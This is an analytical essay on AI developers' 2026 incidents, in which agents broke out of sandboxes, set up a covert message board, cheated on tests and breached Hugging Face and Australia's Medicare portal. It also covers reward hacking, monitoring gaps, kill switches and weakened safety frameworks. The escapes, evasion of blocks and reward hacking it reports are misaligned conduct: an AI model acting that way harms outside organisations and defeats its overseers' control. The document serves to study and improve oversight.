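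People rarely read written records, a problem that AI agents could solve. An engineer who wants to remove an odd-looking check could have an agent search every incident report, code change and discussion for the reason it was added. The search would take minutes, and the engineer wouldn't need to know that a report exists. A company could also have agents run this search automatically before anyone deletes a safety check.

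This works only if somebody recorded the knowledge, so it would not have helped with Fogbank. Agents leave more records than people do, since a company can store their instructions and output. But more text makes the important entries harder to find. According to Anthropic's report, human attention and judgement limit productivity, because people have to read and organise the large volumes of text Claude produces.

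Engineers may also learn less about a system when they no longer write its code. At Anthropic, they now spend more time directing and reviewing the work of AI agents. One told researchers for an Anthropic report that the job meant facing "an army of Claudes", according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*. A reviewer can approve a change that works without learning why the original code was written that way. Engineers also gain much of their tacit knowledge by fixing things that went wrong.

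Fewer beginners are joining to learn that knowledge. Between early 2025 and mid-2026, junior employees fell from 21 to 14 per cent of Anthropic's technical staff, and from 27 to 9 per cent of its technical hires. SignalFire warns that the technology industry could run short of leaders in five to ten years if it stops training newcomers. In the short run, hiring experienced people may instead increase what developers know, because recruits bring lessons from earlier jobs. American mine rescue had a similar age structure before its veterans approached retirement together, but AI developers are growing and can hire experienced people from one another.

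None of this directly measures what employees know. The Anthropic report found no sign that the quality of code had fallen, but a team can produce good code that it could not explain. Anthropic was also reporting on its own product. A better test would be to have engineers explain an old safety check, or repair a fault in their own system, first with the agents and then without them.

The second half of that test matters most in an emergency. If an agent is attacking other companies' computers, its developer may have to shut down every copy of the same model, including the copies that staff use to search their records and repair their code. Staff would then lose access to any knowledge they can reach only through the agents. The developer would need staff who can work without the agents, and a copy of the emergency instructions that staff can open without an agent.

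## Did AI developers learn from their incidents in 2026?

In 2026, agents from at least three AI developers got into other organisations' computers without permission, mostly during training or tests. Developers usually run training and tests in a sandbox, a computing environment isolated from their other systems and often from the internet. When they test a model's hacking skill, they also switch off some of the safeguards in the version customers use, because they learn little about the model's skill if it refuses to hack.

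The table covers five of the best-documented cases. The causes and corrections are those the developers gave in OpenAI's reports and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Dates for the Medicare case come from The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

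| Case | Happened | Found | Made public | Stated cause | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: a research model broke out of its sandbox to post results online | Some weeks before 20 July | During monitored internal use | 20 July | Long-running models keep trying, and existing tests missed this | Paused access, wrote new tests, added a monitor that follows whole sessions |
| OpenAI: statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer | 18 June | August | 24 September | Models looking up answers took actions the company did not intend | Tell affected organisations at once, monitor training more, review tests back to November 2025 |
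| OpenAI: Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | 21 July | Cheating, impossible tasks and unauthorised contact between agents, with no monitor running | Stronger isolation, monitoring of training and tests, clearer rules on stopping a run |
| Anthropic: three incidents in an outside tester's environment | Before 30 July | July | 30 July | Internet access left on by mistake, and reckless behaviour by the models | Several layers of defence, checks before each test, live monitoring |
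| Anthropic: Claude Mythos 5, in tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute | Before 4 August | During the institute's testing | 4 August | The same behaviour, with internet access that testers had allowed | The same practices for all outside testers |

There were many other incidents. By early October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. A Google model got into the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test in May, according to bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a Ukrainian-language report that mentions the case only briefly. None of the five cases in the table came close to the deaths or losses that California's definition of a catastrophe requires.

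### Six weeks of warnings at OpenAI

In its *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI traces the attack to a service that supplied agents with software packages. On 12 May an agent missing a file left a note there asking other agents for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the service became a message board for agents that should have been working alone. By 26 May some agents had also used the service to reach the internet from environments that OpenAI meant to keep offline.

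OpenAI reconstructed much of this later, so the dates show when things happened, which may be before anyone knew about them. But staff noticed some of the activity on three occasions before the attack. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board, along with cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to a hacking test called ExploitGym, whose agents were using the service both as a message board and as a way into the network. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, after the agents' heavy use had taken the service down, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it.

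This time OpenAI took the service offline, withdrew the agents' credentials, blocked the weaknesses it had found and reported them to the vendor. Three early attempts to reach the internet through the rebuilt service failed, so the fixes seem to have worked against the old method. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July. The next day agents reached the internet in a new way and set up another message board, and from 11 to 13 July they broke into Hugging Face.

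Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had attacked it. The next day, OpenAI asked the company, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not find evidence that the attackers were its own agents until 20 July.

The correction of 5 and 6 July did not lapse, and nobody had time to forget it, but it addressed particular weaknesses rather than the broader problem that agents stuck on a task would look for a way out and share what they found. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or its significance, although responders had identified it eight days earlier. At Moura, too, somebody knew about the hazard, but the knowledge did not reach the people making the decisions. OpenAI describes no change in practice after the May sighting or the June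 alert, so under the test used for the mines this was a failure to learn.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) interprets OpenAI's technical report in much the same way. OpenAI largely accepts the criticism. Its blog post says that some early signals "should have" triggered an earlier response, though its technical report, published the same day, says only that they "could have".

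The staff on call in June may have had a reasonable excuse, because agents in a hacking test are there to attack things, so an alert about an attack can look like a sign that the test is working. NASA's engineers reasoned similarly when they classed foam strikes as within their experience. In both cases, treating the event as expected made it harder to notice that it had gone beyond what anyone had planned for.

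The delay also affected the model. OpenAI was training the research model that drove the attack in the same weeks that agents could reach the message board and the internet. It later reviewed one of the training runs behind that model and found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had risen sharply as training went on. Rebuilding the service in July wiped the board but could not undo that training. A mine can still repair a fault completely after leaving it for six weeks, but an AI developer may also have to retrain or discard a model. OpenAI stopped all use of the research model on 25 July.

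METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated the attack with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. METR did not examine the earlier training incidents or OpenAI's planned corrections, so its findings can't show whether the company learned from its incidents. METR has since called for independent investigations of root causes, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

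METR and OpenAI also describe the agents' motives differently. OpenAI says a primary motive was to look up solutions online. METR thinks the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's scoring program worked. Many had already found the right answer by cheating but wrongly believed that the program would check how they got it. If METR is right, hiding the answers better would not have prevented the attack.

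### Safeguards that covered something else

OpenAI had seen a model break out of a sandbox some weeks before the Hugging Face attack. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a research model that could work on one problem for very long periods. In one test, staff told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's messaging system, but the public instructions for the task said to post them on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The sandbox blocked this, and earlier models had given up when that happened, but this one spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then posted on GitHub. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but other people working on the same task had already seen it and used the result.

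OpenAI paused access to the model. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions for longer, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. When staff replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged what they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access, and published this account several weeks later, on 20 July.

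Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI knew that a persistent model might break out of a sandbox, and it had adopted a correction. According to OpenAI, the correction was still working for that model in July. OpenAI also had monitors that read the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem, for many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents. But it had no such monitor running on the tests that led to the attack.

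Developers have good reason to switch off a safeguard that refuses dangerous requests when they are testing a model for dangerous skills. That reason doesn't apply to a monitor that only watches and alerts a person if an agent leaves the test environment. OpenAI instead explains that its monitoring had historically concentrated on internal coding, not research.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. This may be somewhat optimistic, because the company has tuned its monitors using what it learned from the attack. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and in June the staff on call received one but let the test continue. Under OpenAI's new rule, responders to the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On the night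 before Challenger's launch, by contrast, the burden of proof was on the engineers who thought it was unsafe to fly.

Anthropic's safeguards had a similar gap. In early April its security team began a company-wide effort to strengthen defences, and the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. It blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default and used its own models to look for weaknesses in the sandboxes. In August, Anthropic wrote that this work had missed evaluations, especially those run by outside organisations. It monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

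The three incidents that Anthropic reported on 30 July happened in one of those outside environments. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but somebody had left it on by mistake. In one case the fictional target had the same name as a real website. Anthropic thinks the models may have explained away the evidence that they were attacking real systems, and it also blames their willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. It had already described both faults in the system cards, or safety reports, that it publishes with its models. Anthropic therefore knew about these weaknesses and had stronger protection elsewhere, but had not made sure that the outside tester had the same protection.

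Both companies had kept their precautions but applied them to only some of the activities that carried the same hazard. The Navy avoids this by applying SUBSAFE to all work that carries the hazard, whichever department or contractor does it. OpenAI has moved towards that approach. It now requires monitoring for all training and tests that give tool access to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to follow the same practices as its own staff, including checking that the environment is sealed before each test.

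### Twelve weeks to tell Australia

The Medicare case came before the Hugging Face incident but could not have served as a warning, because OpenAI did not know about it at the time. On 18 June, an unreleased model looking for information on medical spending accessed non-public statistics on the Medicare portal. According to bzh.life, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the portal had repeatedly blocked the agent, which kept looking for another way in. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent saw patient records. Agents also accessed data on at least four other Australian government websites.

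OpenAI found the breach in August, six to eleven weeks after it happened, when the Hugging Face incident in July prompted it to search its records. The Australian government hadn't noticed the breach either, and OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing in October that Australia might never have discovered it without OpenAI's message. This was mainly a case of slow detection, and the search is evidence that OpenAI learned something from the July incident.

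The company did worse at passing on what it had found. It notified Hugging Face on the day it linked its agents to the attack there. In its technical report of 26 August, it promised to make clear who decides when to notify affected organisations. But OpenAI did not notify the Australian government until 10 September, between ten days and six weeks after finding the breach, and then did so by emailing a publicly listed address. Kwon said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. According to The Straits Times, he told the hearing that it had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information".

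OpenAI had notified one victim quickly, in July, but had not yet made this a routine, so there was no established practice for it to abandon. Hugging Face was already investigating the attack, and OpenAI called because responders had found Hugging Face's credentials and needed the company to replace them. The Medicare incident was two months old and no longer an emergency, so nothing forced a decision.

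### Learning from a rival

One developer's disclosure did help another. Anthropic began its investigation in July because OpenAI had revealed what happened at Hugging Face, and it reported three incidents of its own nine days after OpenAI's announcement. The disclosure came too late to prevent those incidents, but Anthropic might have kept running tests in the same way if it had not investigated.

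Google's case in May came about two months before the Hugging Face attack, long enough for OpenAI to have checked its own tests if it had been warned. bzh.life doesn't report when Google discovered the breach or whom it told, so it is unclear from that account whether OpenAI missed an opportunity to learn from it.

OpenAI and Anthropic have since both blamed what went wrong in training and testing on tasks that a model can't complete honestly. In ExploitGym, no OpenAI model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and the test's creators say that some may be impossible. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one of the other 700 (0.93/198 divided by 0.07/700). Hard tasks also keep agents working for longer, which gives them more time to find the board, so impossibility may not explain the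 whole difference. Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm that a task has a solution before they set it.

### An old problem in training

A model is reward hacking when it earns a good score without doing the task as its designers intended. About ten years ago, OpenAI published an example in which a program playing a boat-racing game circled to collect points instead of finishing the race. Reward hacking in Anthropic's recent models is a second, smaller case for the recurrence test.

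Anthropic did not notice Claude Sonnet 3.7's tendency to reward hack until late in training. In response, it built tools to detect such behaviour and improved them with each new model. In February 2026 it found signs of the problem in Claude Mythos Preview, discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier version. By spring, its staff were creating training tasks faster than its tools and reviewers could check them. In April it stopped all changes to these tasks for about a month, rebuilt the system and found problems in more than 10 per cent of the tasks.

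The company knew the cause and was using the correction, but the correction had become too small for the amount of work. This differs from both forgetting and the failure to extend monitoring to tests. The company deserves credit for the February episode, because it noticed the problem during training and gave up some progress to fix it. Mines rarely have this problem of scale, because a rule about when to evacuate still works when output doubles. To keep the same level of protection, a developer that checks its training tasks by hand has to hire more reviewers or automate more of the checking each time it adds tasks.

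Even after the rebuild, human reviewers sometimes dismissed a warning as a false alarm and left a flawed task in use. This habit is easy to acquire, because if one warning in fifty is real, a reviewer who dismisses them all will be right 98 per cent of the time. Anthropic says it is tightening the rules for dismissing a warning.

The April review also covered a different training error. Anthropic had found that it had accidentally trained on the models' chain of thought in a fraction of its runs. It tries hard to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide its real reasoning. It traced the error to several misconfigurations and found other problems that had built up as code accumulated. Of these cases, this one looks most like memory decay, because the company knew the rule and meant to follow it. But it would count as forgetting only if earlier runs had been free of the error, and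 Anthropic's account doesn't establish that.

To test how much flawed training tasks matter, Anthropic then trained a large model on 80 real tasks that earlier models had cheated on or that reviewers had found open to cheating. In simulations based partly on the summer's incidents, this model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other organisations' systems. The same model before that training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less. The experiment shows that reward hacking can produce such behaviour, but not how much it contributed to the actual incidents, because the experiment probably used a far higher concentration of flawed tasks than an ordinary training run. Anthropic describes this link to the incidents as a hypothesis.

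### Too soon to forget

Staff turnover can't explain what happened at OpenAI between May and July. Given the estimated attrition and growth of its technical staff, 91 per cent of the people working there when the team noticed the message board would still have been there 40 days later, when the service failed. The people who knew about the board had not left, but the leaders who needed the information didn't have it. That is a problem of communication and authority, and it could have happened without any turnover.

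A better defence of the developers is that each new model fails in ways nobody has seen before. OpenAI's earlier models stopped when they reached the edge of a sandbox, and safeguards designed for them were reasonable at the time. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also used previously unknown software flaws. On this view, the companies did learn from each incident, but by then their models could do something new.

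Whether two incidents count as the same failure depends on how broadly we describe them, as it did with the shuttle's O-rings and foam. Nearly every incident here is new if we list the software flaws, but all are repeats if we say only that a capable model did something unwanted, which is too broad a lesson for anyone to have used. The most useful description identifies a precaution that would have prevented both incidents. For OpenAI's long-running model and the Hugging Face attack, that precaution was a monitor able to pause a run, and OpenAI had already built one. New capabilities explain why agents could get out of the sandbox, but not why nobody was watching that test for the kind of behaviour OpenAI had already seen elsewhere.

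These incidents were also frequent, unlike fatal accidents at a coal mine. A developer with dozens of cases to study should be able to learn much faster than a mine, but only if it finds out about them quickly. An aircraft carrier's crew would hear of a mistake within seconds, but OpenAI took weeks to learn of the Medicare breach, and it trained and tested other models in the meantime. By October it was spending more than $500,000 a day to have its AI models search about 50 petabytes of records for similar incidents.

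A search on that scale will turn up old cases, so the number of disclosures could rise while the number of new incidents falls. To find out whether the developers are improving, we would have to count incidents by the date they happened, compare that count with the amount of work agents did in the same period, and allow for recent incidents that may still be undiscovered. The companies have not published the figures outsiders would need to do this.

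OpenAI's accounts show how differently people can interpret an escape. In a post on 20 July, it presented the long-running model as a success for cautious deployment because staff had found the problems, paused access and fixed them. The same day, its security team linked the company's agents to the attack on Hugging Face. Five weeks later, OpenAI called that attack a "warning shot" and wrote that its models' behaviour had fallen well short of what it wanted. The July post was accurate about the model it described, but it treated the incident as a disaster avoided rather than one that almost happened, and near misses described that way tend to reassure people.

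Forgetting becomes possible only now that the companies have changed their practices. The new rules will interrupt a lot of harmless work, which will probably lead to pressure to relax them. OpenAI has already been adjusting the monitor on its long-running model to stop work less often, and says it can do this without weakening the protection. That may well be right, since people soon stop trusting a monitor that keeps interrupting work for no reason. But the first cuts to the shuttle's inspections also did little harm. Outsiders could check whether the protection had weakened if OpenAI replayed the original failures after every adjustment and published how many the monitor still caught.

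## How prepared are AI developers for a catastrophic incident?

To be ready for a catastrophic incident, an AI developer needs a way to detect one, a person with the authority to stop a model, and tested methods for halting a training run and withdrawing a deployed model. It also needs trained staff in reserve, contacts in governments and at rival companies, a recovery plan, and rehearsals to test the rest. OpenAI has published plans for several of these, and the incidents of 2026 tested some of them.

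### Detecting a problem and stopping it

OpenAI expanded its monitoring after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. The company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system in which detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each fragment of text, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring takes roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the monitored models use to produce their output, which is a lot for a precaution.

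When OpenAI replayed its recordings of the July attack, the new monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The breach came more than a day after that point, so even a slow response would have been fast enough if somebody had decided to act on the alert.

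A real alert came on 20 September, when a research model in training found a gap in its sandbox's internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically but didn't. OpenAI wrote that this led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped", as quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. Staff shut the run down by hand about two and a half hours later.

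OpenAI has since built a better off switch. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can halt a model's output anywhere in the company's research infrastructure within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Every research job has an identification number, which the software running the model checks with Control Room before producing any output. If someone has stopped the job, the software produces none. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* explains that the job itself may keep running but gets no more output from the model, so the system doesn't depend on the job shutting itself down.

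If OpenAI's Control Room fails or someone attacks it, it blocks every request until it works again. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that this already applied to research on frontier models in November and would cover other research within days. The design is safe, but each fault will interrupt a lot of harmless work, and engineers will be tempted to bypass the system. OpenAI continually checks for models running outside it.

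The 35 seconds begin only when someone gives the order. In September someone read the alert, but the staff still lost more than two hours, partly because they were unsure what to do. With Control Room they wouldn't have had to shut the run down by hand, but someone would still have had to decide to stop it. CIOL also notes that OpenAI has published no independent tests of the system and no figures on how often it has stopped a job or how often the alarm was false.

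### Who may stop a model?

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the chief executive, or someone they designate, makes every final decision about whether a model is safe enough to release. A board committee can review these decisions, and the full board can reverse them. The Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations but cannot block a release.

The framework also has a fast track for a severe risk that develops quickly. In the first version, from 2023, OpenAI gave the Preparedness team the right to request it. In the 2025 version, OpenAI wrote only "we can request", which doesn't specify who makes the request. Neither version sets a deadline for responding to a request.

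*On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a post by the blogger thezvi, proposes giving each of four groups a "big red button" to halt things in an emergency until there is time to think. The post compares this with the Challenger launch, where engineers could advise but had no veto. OpenAI moved some way towards the proposal for research in August 2026, with its 30-minute rule for top-priority alerts. The September incident happened about a month later. If that alert had top priority, staff took about five times as long as the rule allowed.

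Control Room covers only research, not withdrawing a model from customers. Other companies may have built products on a released model by the time its developer discovers that it is dangerous, so switching it off could also cause harm. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, describes an AI Safety Incident Response Plan with procedures for judging how severe an incident is, notifying the right internal teams and containing the harm. The framework does not state how quickly OpenAI could withdraw a model or whether the company has ever tried to do so.

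OpenAI also uses two definitions of catastrophe. Its governance framework, written to meet legal requirements, uses California's threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Its *Preparedness Framework* is for harm to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An incident that killed 200 people would meet the first definition but not the second. Staff would still have a response plan, since it covers a broad range of incidents, but they would need to know which set of rules governed their decisions.

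### Reserves, contacts and recovery

In its 2025 framework, OpenAI requires security staff to be on call around the clock for its more dangerous models. That covers the first hours of an emergency. A longer emergency would need more people who already know the systems, and the company's frameworks contain no plan for keeping such people in reserve.

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, which shows that a developer can find extra people. But this was a planned effort with months to run. Product engineers won't be much help on the first night of an emergency unless they already have training and access to the right systems.

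OpenAI promises to work out whether the law requires it to report an incident, and whether it should contact anyone else outside the company. This plan was in place when OpenAI found the breach of Australia's Medicare portal, but the company was still slow to notify the government. An up-to-date contact list would have solved only part of that problem, because OpenAI had also chosen to wait for more facts. The governance framework describes no arrangement for warning rivals privately.

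Recovery includes repairing the damage and learning from the incident. For its more dangerous models, OpenAI's 2025 framework requires the company to record every change to its systems and have procedures for reversing those changes, which would help engineers restore a version they trust. The governance framework calls for longer-term fixes to the root causes after an investigation. But the step most likely to help the company remember an incident is optional. OpenAI says only that it "may also conduct a retrospective if needed" to record what it learned.

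### The drills that OpenAI stopped promising

OpenAI once planned to rehearse for emergencies. When it introduced its first framework, it announced that the Preparedness team would "conduct regular safety drills", in a passage that thezvi quotes. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) explained that drills would build "muscle memory" for emergencies the company could foresee and test whether its response could withstand the pressures of its business and culture. The framework made the Safety Advisory Group responsible for calling drills and recommended at least one a year.

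Sixteen months later, OpenAI dropped the promise. The tenth of twelve entries in the change log of its 2025 framework reads "Deprioritize safety drills". OpenAI said it was shifting its attention to "a more durable approach" of continuously assessing its safeguards and red-teaming them (attacking them to find weaknesses). Neither the rest of that framework nor the 2026 governance framework mentions drills.

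Red-teaming has some advantages over a yearly drill. A drill tests one imagined emergency on one day, and at a company that changes its systems every few weeks, the result soon goes out of date. Red-teaming can continue all year. It can also include people. For example, OpenAI suggests in its 2025 framework studying whether the staff who receive a monitor's alerts understand them and act in time.

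However, red-teaming as OpenAI describes it mostly tests whether safeguards work. The 2023 framework also addressed whether managers would act under commercial pressure. Attacking a sandbox can reveal a hole in it, but not whether a manager will hesitate to interrupt an expensive training run at night. In the September incident, detection, which OpenAI tests continually, took minutes, but deciding what to do when the automatic stop failed took hours. A drill in which someone secretly disabled the automatic stop would have had a good chance of exposing that confusion. Staff might have moved faster if the model had been doing something worse than talking to a chatbot, but nobody can be sure of that without a drill.

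OpenAI's frameworks do not show whether the company ever held the drills. If it never did, it failed to carry out a good intention, which is not the same as forgetting. If it did, dropping them looks more like deliberate unlearning, because the company considered the practice, decided against it and published the reason. A developer can also hold drills without announcing them, so the absence of a promise is weak evidence about practice at OpenAI or its rivals.

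The cost of a drill can't have been much of an obstacle. If fifty people at a company with 4,500 staff spent one day a year on a drill, it would take up about one in 20,000 of the company's working days. OpenAI now accepts a far larger cost for monitoring, so it seems unlikely that it was just trying to save money. A likelier explanation is that its staff prefer technical safeguards, which they know how to build and measure.

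Yearly drills would be too infrequent in any case. In the trial of resuscitation training, few people who practised yearly could still perform resuscitation well. At the estimated rates of growth and attrition, only 42 per cent of OpenAI's technical staff at one drill would have been there for the previous one. Members of the Safety Advisory Group serve one-year terms, so anyone OpenAI did not reappoint would take part in about one drill.

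### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI stopped important work at least three times between July and September:

| When | What stopped | For how long | How work resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July, immediately after the Hugging Face incident | Frontier models in research clusters that could run code or use tools with access to the internet | Varied between projects | Project by project, under new controls |
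| Announced on 18 August | Reinforcement learning for the latest models intended for release | Two weeks | With stronger sandboxes and wider monitoring, but the largest planned run stayed on hold |
| September, after the incident on the 20th | Training and evaluation of the most capable models | 11 days | From 1 October, without access to the live internet |

Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026), a Chinese news report on OpenAI's account, gives the length of the September halt, and The Insider gives the date it ended. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) links that halt to the incident on 20 September.

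These pauses are good evidence that a developer under heavy competition will sometimes stop valuable work. The company reported "great cost and delays" to its research. Its safety lead, Mia Glaese, described the situation as "very far from everything running back to normal", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. But the pauses were partial, with smaller training runs continuing in August, and outsiders can't tell how much the company would have done in those weeks without pausing.

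They are much weaker evidence that OpenAI can stop a disaster in progress. The attack on Hugging Face had been over for a week when OpenAI linked it to its own agents, and the September model had lost its access before the 11-day halt took full effect. In both cases managers had time to think and were acting to prevent a repeat. The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, mentioned in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), was even easier in one respect, because no customer depended on an unreleased model.

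OpenAI had also foreseen a situation much like the one behind its August pause. In 2023 it illustrated its framework with an imaginary case in which staff forecast that a model would reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, the highest on its scale, within six months. The advisers use the fast track, the chief executive agrees, and training stops until safeguards are ready. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI decided that its model Astra might already have reached that level. It confirmed this on 1 September in *Path to Astra*.

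So the company had foreseen the problem but been too optimistic about the warning it would get. It had also written in 2025 that it expected to update its framework before any model became this capable, but Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that it was still rewriting the document on 18 August.

It is hard to tell whether OpenAI kept its promise to stop. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the framework as committing the company to pause development at the Critical level. Under the framework's 2025 text, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. In August, OpenAI let some work on Astra continue under its strictest security controls and kept many other projects paused. If those controls met the standard, it kept the promise. But OpenAI had not published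 the standard beforehand, so it was in effect judging its own compliance.

### Erosion or correction?

Developers revise their frameworks often, and they have to, because models change. The difficulty is to distinguish a correction from a gradual weakening. The change log in OpenAI's 2025 framework is some help:

| Subject | 2023 | 2025 | What the change log mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety drills | Recommended at least once a year | Given lower priority | The change and the reason |
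| Tests on models fine-tuned for misuse | Promised | An example of what to do if outsiders will be able to download the model | Nothing about this change |
| Risk reports to advisers, leadership and board | Every month | To advisers, for each covered release | The new reports, but not the end of the monthly ones |
| A rival releases a dangerous model with weak safeguards | No provision | OpenAI may lower its own safeguards, under conditions | A new approach to such cases, but not that it allows lower safeguards |

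Dropping the drills was one of the more honest changes in this record, because readers could find it and dispute the reason. OpenAI's decision to drop its promise to test fine-tuned models is harder to defend. The company may have had a good reason, such as that customers couldn't fine-tune most of its models in a dangerous way, but readers had to compare the two documents line by line to find the change.

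Promises to pause are the most expensive to keep, so developers face the most pressure to drop them. Anthropic's revised policy of February 2026 dropped an earlier commitment to pause. A serious argument for such a change is that if one developer stops and its competitors don't, a dangerous model may arrive just as soon from a less careful company, and the developer that stopped will have less influence over what happens next. A promise that a company would break under pressure may also be worse than none, because governments and employees might rely on it.

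A promise to stop only when stopping is commercially safe has little force in the situation it was meant for. OpenAI's provision about rivals shows the same problem on a smaller scale. The company may lower its safeguards only if this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, if it admits the change publicly and if it remains more careful than the rival. These conditions are sensible, but if every developer adopted them, each could lower its safeguards to just above those of the least careful company, which would then set the standard for the industry.

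Two months after dropping the commitment, Anthropic froze all changes to its training tasks for about a month, so a company can evidently pause without having promised to. But outsiders can no longer point to a stated limit that the company has crossed, and they would need to do so most when a pause might make the company lose its lead. For that reason, the change looks like an erosion of accountability, even if Anthropic's judgement about the risks turns out to be right.

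### Grading the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades twelve developers' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers, who work or worked at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management, gave a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and the Canadian company Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent.

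They also worked out what a company would score if it copied the best commitment that any of the twelve had made on each criterion. That came to 54 per cent, three times the median. The gap was widest for governance:

| Area | Best of all twelve combined | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides and who checks | 75% | 20% |
| Treatment: safeguards and monitoring | 54% | 21% |
| Identification: finding possible risks | 47% | 16% |
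| Analysis: measuring risks and setting limits | 39% | 17% |

Deciding who may stop a model in an emergency, and who checks that decision, needs no new science, so developers could copy these arrangements from one another now. Yet the median score for having an executive responsible for risk was zero, and only Anthropic described such a post in detail. Seven of the twelve developers scored zero on internal audit. Stelling and colleagues also found that most developers used phrases such as "may consider" about major steps like pausing, and often left it unclear who had the final say. For the risk of losing control of a model, developers typically described open research questions instead of safeguards.

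The totals measure companies against SaferAI's own ideal, because one of the paper's authors, Siméon Campos, had also led the proposal that the criteria came from. A developer that disagreed with that ideal would score badly without necessarily being unsafe. The paper also says that low scores may be natural in a field with so little experience.

A larger limitation is that they graded published commitments. The events of 2026 show that practice can fall short of these commitments or exceed them. OpenAI had a written incident response plan in May, but in June its on-call staff let a test continue after a security alert. Its 2025 framework did not promise anything like Control Room, but the company built it. The AI Safety Index, produced by a campaign group called the Future of Life Institute, is broader. According to Stelling and colleagues, it uses 33 indicators in six areas and covers safety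 practices beyond the frameworks. But outside graders can assess only what a company publishes or agrees to tell them.

### What outsiders cannot see

The most obvious gap in the evidence is spending. OpenAI has given figures for its monitoring and its search of old records, which are mainly detection costs. These figures don't show what the company spends on rehearsals, reserve staff or recovery, or whether that budget existed before July. If the budget rose after the summer's incidents, that would fit the familiar pattern of spending more after a disaster. The useful comparison will be with the budget after two or three quiet years.

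Outsiders don't know how many people at each developer could shut down a model at short notice, whether they have ever done it, or how the company would work if it had to switch off the agents that write most of its code. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed emergency plan would help an attacker, but that isn't a reason to withhold the date of the last drill or how long staff took to stop the model in it.

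In November 2026 OpenAI began letting four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a secure on-site workspace, conversations with employees and a procedure for disputes. The assessments cover alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. Emergency response isn't listed, although assessors who can talk to on-call staff are better placed to find out whether those staff know what to do in an emergency than people who only read the frameworks.

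## Can outside bodies keep the memory that companies lose?

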